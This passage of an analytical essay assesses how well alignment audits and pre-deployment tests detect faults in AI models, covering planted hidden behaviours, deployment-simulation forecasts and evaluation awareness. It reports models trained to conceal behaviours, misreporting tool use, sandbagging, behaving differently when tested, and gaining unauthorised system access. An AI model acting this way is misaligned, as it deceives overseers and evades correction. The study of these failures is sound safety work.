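These percentages come from multiplying the miss rates, which assumes that the four models with each behaviour are equally hard to audit. If they aren't, repeating a method will help less than the table suggests. The middle row also overstates the benefit of repetition because every investigator with Petri read the same summaries and would have missed whatever they left out. Sheshadri and colleagues had run Petri on each model beforehand and saved the 50 most striking conversations.

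Giving one investigator two methods is also different from running them separately, because one method can displace the other. Investigators with Petri's summaries could chat with the model as freely as those without them, but they found the concern for animals far less often. They questioned the model roughly a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

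For some behaviours, changing the method helps far more than repeating it. On one version of the model that argues against AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. A list of concepts active inside the model raised that to 8, and the varied questions with prepared opening words raised it to 15. An auditor with only chat would need about 43 runs to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with those questions. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, every tool that examined its internals failed to reveal the behaviour. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

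*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found a similar benefit from using different models as auditors. On a set of benchmark tasks with known errors, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of the errors on its own, while five models together found 83.3%. After the models had also read summaries of how agents had carried out the tasks, Gemini's share rose to 66.7%, but the combined share rose only to 87.5%, because other models had already found most of the additional errors Gemini caught. Pooling findings also pools the models' mistakes, so someone has to sort the real errors from the false ones. Gemini alone had reported 114 supposed errors in 50 tasks.

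How a model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the tools did. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained all 56 models not to confess, some more thoroughly than others. According to their summary of the work, the more thorough training cut confession rates from 9% or 51%, depending on how the behaviour had been planted, to 1% or 2%. Training models not to confess also lowered detection. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though these groups differed both in how the behaviour had been planted and in how thoroughly the models had learned to conceal it. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

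### Planting faults to measure a test

These experiments suggest a way to estimate how well a test detects each kind of fault before relying on it. Designers plant known faults, run the test and count how many it detects. Software engineers do this when they deliberately add small errors to a program to see whether its tests detect them. With AI models, designers can also vary the strength of a fault, for instance by training one model to flatter users in 5% of conversations and another in 50%, to find the weakest version that the test detects.

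Researchers have begun to check their auditors in this way. In *rTaste* (2026), three AI auditors judged experiments that AI research agents had designed. To test the auditors, the researchers had a model with no other role in the study insert one known defect into each of ten finished experiments. Using a separate model is sensible because an auditor might more easily recognise the kind of defect it would have planted itself.

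A useful calibration also needs sound models. AuditBench has none, so it measures how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour but not how often it raises a false alarm. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and correctly identified all five. This is encouraging, but by the formula for a run of successes, three catches out of three rule out only miss rates above 63%. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, and Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was sabotaging the company openly.

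AuditBench is much larger, but its 896 runs with each set of tools cover only 14 behaviours, so the sample size for judging how a test would do on new kinds of behaviour is 14. Even if a test caught all 14, and they were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, the 95% upper bound on the share of such behaviours it misses would be 19%.

The main objection to calibrating tests on models with planted behaviours is that these behaviours aren't a random sample. Researchers choose which faults to plant, and natural ones may be different. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models were narrowly trained in one explicit behaviour. Such training changes a small and readable part of a model, so these behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerged more diffusely.

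Planting a fault can also leave clues besides the faulty behaviour itself. Each of Anthropic's ten models had its planted behaviour written into its instructions, and Boyer notes that the agent probing the models sometimes used those instructions to discover the behaviour. A natural fault comes with no such description. In AuditBench, an error in the training data taught some of the models to add an invented user reply after their own answers. The worst affected model did so in 66.3% of responses on a test designed to provoke it. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed the problem in the investigators' transcripts, corrected the data and repeated their experiments. Before the correction, people could have learned to recognise some of the altered models by this unintended habit.

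The quality of the training also affects what a test finds. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models with planted biases in clinical settings. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor identified it, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with a gender bias, those that kept more of the original model's quality in conversation revealed less to one of the auditing tools. Among models with a racial bias, however, those that were more accurate on their own task revealed more. A tester could therefore get a very different figure from clumsily made models than from well-made ones, and there is no simple correction.

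Most of these problems make tests look better than they are. Experience with ordinary models weakly supports this. According to Boyer, Anthropic's investigator found that production models would generate harmful content, but it missed subtler problems such as blackmail. But the agent that found seven of the ten planted behaviours also found some in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what Anthropic calls spiritual bliss. Natural faults may also be easier to find than those in AuditBench, because the model may not have been taught to hide them.

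Designers therefore learn more from calibration when a test misses a planted fault than when it catches one. A test that misses a crude planted fault will probably miss a subtler natural one of the same kind. If it catches the planted fault, the designers still know more than if they had never tried. Anthropic's work has another weakness, which is easier to fix. It used the same hidden-goal puzzle to develop and test its investigator, so the investigator may do worse on a new one.

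### Several validation goals from the same designers

A designer who worries about the gaps in q might write two or three validation goals and require the plan to meet them all. This helps only if the added goals cover something q leaves out. If the designer splits the coffee agent's nine requirements into three tests of three, a plan still passes all three tests exactly when it meets the original nine requirements.

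In the earlier example of 1,000 specifications, 700 were wrong, and limits on noise and spending missed only the 70 with the theft loophole and the 70 with the puddle, so b is 20%. Suppose the same designers write a second goal, which limits the number of visitors and forbids sending orders out of the building. It catches only the specifications that use couriers, which the first goal had already caught, so a specification that passes both goals is still only 67% likely to be right. If the designers ask a housemate instead, the housemate may first suggest that nobody else's coffee should go missing. That requirement catches the theft loophole, and raises the probability that a passing specification is right to 80%.

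A second author helps, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that it would be unwise to multiply the two authors' chances of missing a problem as if they were independent. People who share an idea of what making coffee involves will forget the cup because nobody needs to mention it. Someone with a different background, such as a cleaner, might think of the puddle sooner than another engineer would.

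Two teams who work separately can roughly estimate how many loopholes both have missed. Suppose the first team's goal catches 12 loopholes in a collection of trial specifications, the second team's catches 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second goal caught half of the first goal's 12, so its 10 may be about half of all the loopholes, which would put the total at 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about 4. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. But if the teams tend to notice the same things, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so 4 is better treated as a minimum.

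Trying q on deliberately faulty versions of g takes fewer resources than training a faulty model, but choosing the faults takes just as much care. Designers who thought of couriers when they wrote q will think of couriers again when they choose faults to plant, and even if q catches all ten of those faults, that won't show whether it would catch one involving puddles. Someone who hasn't seen q should choose the faults, preferably from records of what real agents have done, such as DeepMind's collection.

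Gillen's scheme uses the same world model to check the plan against every validation goal, even when different people wrote the goals. If that model gets the couriers' bill wrong, three separately written spending limits are no better than one. A second world model might help if other people built it from other data. If the two models predicted different bills, someone could review the plan before the agent ordered anything.

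## From the test to real use

In Gillen's scheme, the agent gets its verdict from its world model before it makes any coffee. It may still break q in a real kitchen, because the prediction was wrong or because it follows a different plan.

### After the verdict

The prediction has nine parts, one for each item in q. If the world model gets each item right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right only 83% of the time. Some items are much harder to predict than others. Noise over the next five minutes depends mostly on the kettle, while the number of visitors over the next week depends on people the agent may know nothing about. In a footnote, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* also sets aside whether the world model stays stable. The test's verdict is based on the world model at the time of the test, which an agent that keeps learning may later revise.

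Designers can make the agent carry out exactly the plan it tested instead of the one it made for u, but if something unexpected happens, such as the kettle blowing a fuse, the agent has to give up or make a new plan. By then it takes h to be true, so it plans for g alone, and the new plan has not been compared with q. Suppose each new plan has a 5% chance of exploiting a loophole, independently of the others. After ten changes of plan, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the new plans exploits a loophole.

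The agent could repeat the test before each new plan. But an unrigged test has to use a copy of the world model from before the agent's first action, and in that copy the kettle still works. If the designers update the copy, the agent's actions can affect the result again.

If Gillen extended the scheme to catch breaches partway through a plan, the agent could measure noise and spending as it went instead of predicting them. Measurements are more accurate than predictions but easier to rig, since the agent could, for example, unplug the noise meter. It would still notice some breaches too late, because it can't take back information that has left the building.

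### Forecasts checked against real use

Nobody can measure these gaps in Gillen's agent, because it exists only as an outline. The most direct measurement of a similar gap comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., July 2026), which compared predictions about new models with what the models did after release.

They took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A third model, the grader, then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about tool use. They used the share of replies with each kind to forecast how often it would occur after release. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5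 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All of them came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and none had file attachments.

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any of its members looked at the results. The team later found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting them made its own method look worse.

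It compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
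|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its advantage over the difficult prompts is more convincing, but the only forecasts made before release didn't clearly show that advantage. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final figure as confirmation.

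The best-known result is about predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and three of those five involve extremism. No model had ever given an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts showed no change between models and were counted as wrong each time. Without these three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. But the three cases show that a test every model passes can miss a change in real use. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies, up from 0.8 for GPT-5.2,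 while its score on the difficult prompts stayed perfect.

Across 60 combinations of fault and release, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Any method that identifies the common faults will get a high correlation, because some faults are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. For the 27 cases with forbidden content, the correlation with the real rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.89 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.83 for the previous model's rates.

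When a new model behaves much like the previous one, as GPT-5.4 did in many categories, it is hard to make a better forecast than the previous model's rates. The simulation's forecast was more accurate than those rates for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the last one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

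### Why some forecasts missed

The simulation's largest error was on a fault OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI already knew about this fault, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and had a grader to detect it. A developer with a limit of 10 cases per 100,000 would have passed the model, even though its real rate was more than three times that limit.

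Forecasts can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation treats the same conversations differently from the real product. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, collected after release. Let A be its simulated rate of a fault on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its simulated rate on its own conversations, and C its real rate. Then

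A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

A/C is the error in the forecast. It is the product of A/B, the error due to different conversations, and B/C, the error due to an unrealistic test environment. The two errors can cancel, for instance if A/B is 2 and B/C is one half, which makes A/C equal to 1.

With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold miss. The team suspects the main cause was that the environment generated replies with different software from the real product's, and says it has since fixed this.

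For the coffee agent, a change in conversations is like a user starting to ask for tea, and an unrealistic environment is like a world model with the wrong kitchen in it. In OpenAI's data, unrealistic environments produced the worst misses. But people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in similar ways, so changed inputs could still matter a lot when a new agent can do much more than the old one.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a command's result depends on files and websites outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on the real ones would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used another language model to simulate the results of commands, which makes it a rough counterpart of Gillen's world model. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated session and asked which was real,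 it at first chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past results, and read-only versions of online services. A convincing result can still be wrong, though, and a world model is no use if it produces a plausible shopping bill when the real one is ten times larger.

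These comparisons also measure how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts, which may not match the model's actual faults. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception in both the simulated and the real conversations, the forecast will look accurate, but both measured rates of deception will be too low. To identify deception, the grader often depends on what the model's written reasoning reveals about its intentions.

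People outside OpenAI can use a weaker version of the method. The team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

### Recognising a test

Another advantage of real conversations over tests that people write is that they give a model less reason to think it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2.

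| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning considers how overseers will judge it | 62–76% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". With signs this clear, Santos-Grueiro's formula puts no limit on how differently a model could behave in a test and in use. The rates for simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

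*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered several yes-or-no questions about every transcript, and the number of answers that pointed to a test was its rating of how test-like the transcript was. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

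A set of questions that worked well for one model could underestimate another's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. Every judge found the real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. That is a possible weakness in OpenAI's simulation, where a new model continues a conversation that an older model began. OpenAI's main comparison would not reveal the problem, because its figures for simulated conversations come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Successive models from one company may be similar enough for the problem not to matter much.

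A model can also recognise a test by its subject. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in an imaginary AI company as research assistants, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers closely imitated a real coding tool and first used ordinary tasks taken from their own staff's work. When shown a test session and a real one, the best model correctly identified the test only 62% of the time. The models recognised the tests far more reliably when the tasks were the sabotage scenarios, often because the situation was so sensitive.

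Souly and colleagues separate test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from test awareness caused by the task itself. A more realistic environment reduces the first kind but perhaps not the second, because companies probably don't yet use models for such high-stakes tasks, and a well-informed model could infer from this that it is in a test. If companies later used models for the same tasks, a model might have the same suspicion in real use, and the test would then still be representative.

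### Behaving differently because of it

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. EvalDetectBench measures only the ability to recognise tests, so showing whether behaviour changes requires other evidence.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) looked at both questions in 37 open models, which anyone can download and run. Of these, 24 recognised tests better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the same kind of task. Some models were only recognising the format. When the researchers rewrote tests as casual chat and real requests as test questions, the score of one model from Google's Gemma family fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost the same as guessing. An agent can therefore behave differently in a test without understanding what a test is, by responding to a feature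 that tests usually have.

Nayan and colleagues measured behaviour by keeping harmful requests the same and changing what they told the model about the situation. Across 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of the time when told the situation was real and 10.7% when told it was hypothetical. A wider experiment tested four changes of wording on 35 models, and 21 of the 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect. In one model, the word "hypothetical" raised compliance with harmful requests by 30 percentage points.

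On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both messages made the models more careful, so these changes don't simply amount to good behaviour in tests and bad behaviour elsewhere.

The study compared six measures of awareness in pairs, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. It concludes that recognising a test and responding to it are largely separate. However, the one significant correlation, between recognising tests and resisting changes in framing, was strong and negative (−0.79). Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be more easily swayed by how the researchers described the situation. This gives some reason to worry about stronger models, although the open models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters and are much weaker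 than the best current systems.

A model not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and could distinguish tests from real conversations using each model's internal activity. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

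In the UK institute's study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. The newer model may have suspected less, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often. When Souly and colleagues asked it directly, it recognised the sabotage tests slightly better than the older model did, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

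Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all of those in the sample that people read were false alarms. This is some evidence against a general tendency to sabotage research. But both newer Claude models often refused to help with the safety research at all, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done if it had accepted the work. The tests could also miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge.

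Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. In these tests, models are supposed to break into simulated systems, but the same commands do harm when the system is real. An agent could therefore cause damage while pursuing a goal that would be acceptable if its beliefs about the situation were true, so these incidents don't by themselves show that the models had bad goals.

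### Too weak to fail

An agent with the wrong goal may pass because it isn't capable enough to do anything worse. A coffee agent that would take a housemate's fresh cup will make its own coffee if it can't open the housemate's door. The test result is correct about what the agent did, but the agent behaved well only because of a limitation that a better arm would remove.

Suppose a company tests 100 agents of three kinds, and the test catches nine out of ten of those that want to do harm and can.

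| Kind of agent | Number tested | Number that pass | Harmful among those that pass, now | Harmful among those that pass, after an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong goal, too weak to act on it | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong goal, able to act on it | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 2 | 52 |

About 98% of the agents that pass are harmless now, but only 37% have the right goal. If an upgrade makes the weak agents capable, 63% of those that passed will be harmful, even though their goals haven't changed.

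Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, depends on the same distinction when it considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Only later does it argue that severe hidden misalignment is itself very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment tests. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it seems.

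In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. They concluded this mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They therefore accepted the conclusion about harm without accepting the tests as good evidence about goals.

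The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for a second review in November, which dealt with AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of automation, so reassurance based on the models' weakness may not last long.

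Testers can partly separate ability from goals by asking an agent to do the harmful thing in a safe setting. If the coffee agent can open the housemate's door when told to, but makes its own coffee when left alone, weakness doesn't explain the pass. If it can't open the door, the pass shows little about what it would do with a better arm. This check depends on the agent making an honest effort, because an agent that hides its strength will look too weak to do harm. Li and colleagues note that a model may deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

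### Situations with no earlier use

OpenAI's method can find only what occurs in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

The team calculated in advance a limit on how common unknown kinds of misbehaviour could be. It assumed that its audit would find any new fault that appeared at least ten times among roughly 700,000 replies, and that there were at most ten such faults. At 95% confidence, finding none would then rule out new faults more common than about one reply in 35,000. A fault just below that rate would still occur nearly 2,900 times in 100 million replies. The assumption about the audit has little support so far. The main evidence is that, in retrospect, the audit would have caught calculator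 hacking in GPT-5.1, which was a fairly common fault.

When testers know which conversations are likely to produce a rare failure, they can sample those conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a certain dangerous request, and the model fails in 1% of those, which makes one failure in 10 million overall. If the testers collect 10,000 conversations of that kind, they should see about 100 failures. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by 1/100,000 gives the right overall rate. But they need to know which request is dangerous and have 10,000 realistic examples of it.

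Monitoring after release can cover far more cases, but the harm may already have happened by then. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three of its four incidents. The search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

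None of this helps with a situation that has never occurred. Past conversations can't show what a model will do with a tool that earlier models didn't have, and the UK institute had to invent its sabotage scenarios because it had no real ones to copy. The coffee agent's designers can compare their world model's predictions with years of ordinary mornings, but nobody has used a machine that copies strawberries cell by cell. Its designers could have it copy a few cells, then a seed, and check the world model's predictions before allowing each next step. That would reveal some errors while the jobs were small. But one requirement in Gillen's q concerns the biomass within 100 kilometres after 5,000 days, so they would have to wait more than 13 years to check even the first of those predictions.
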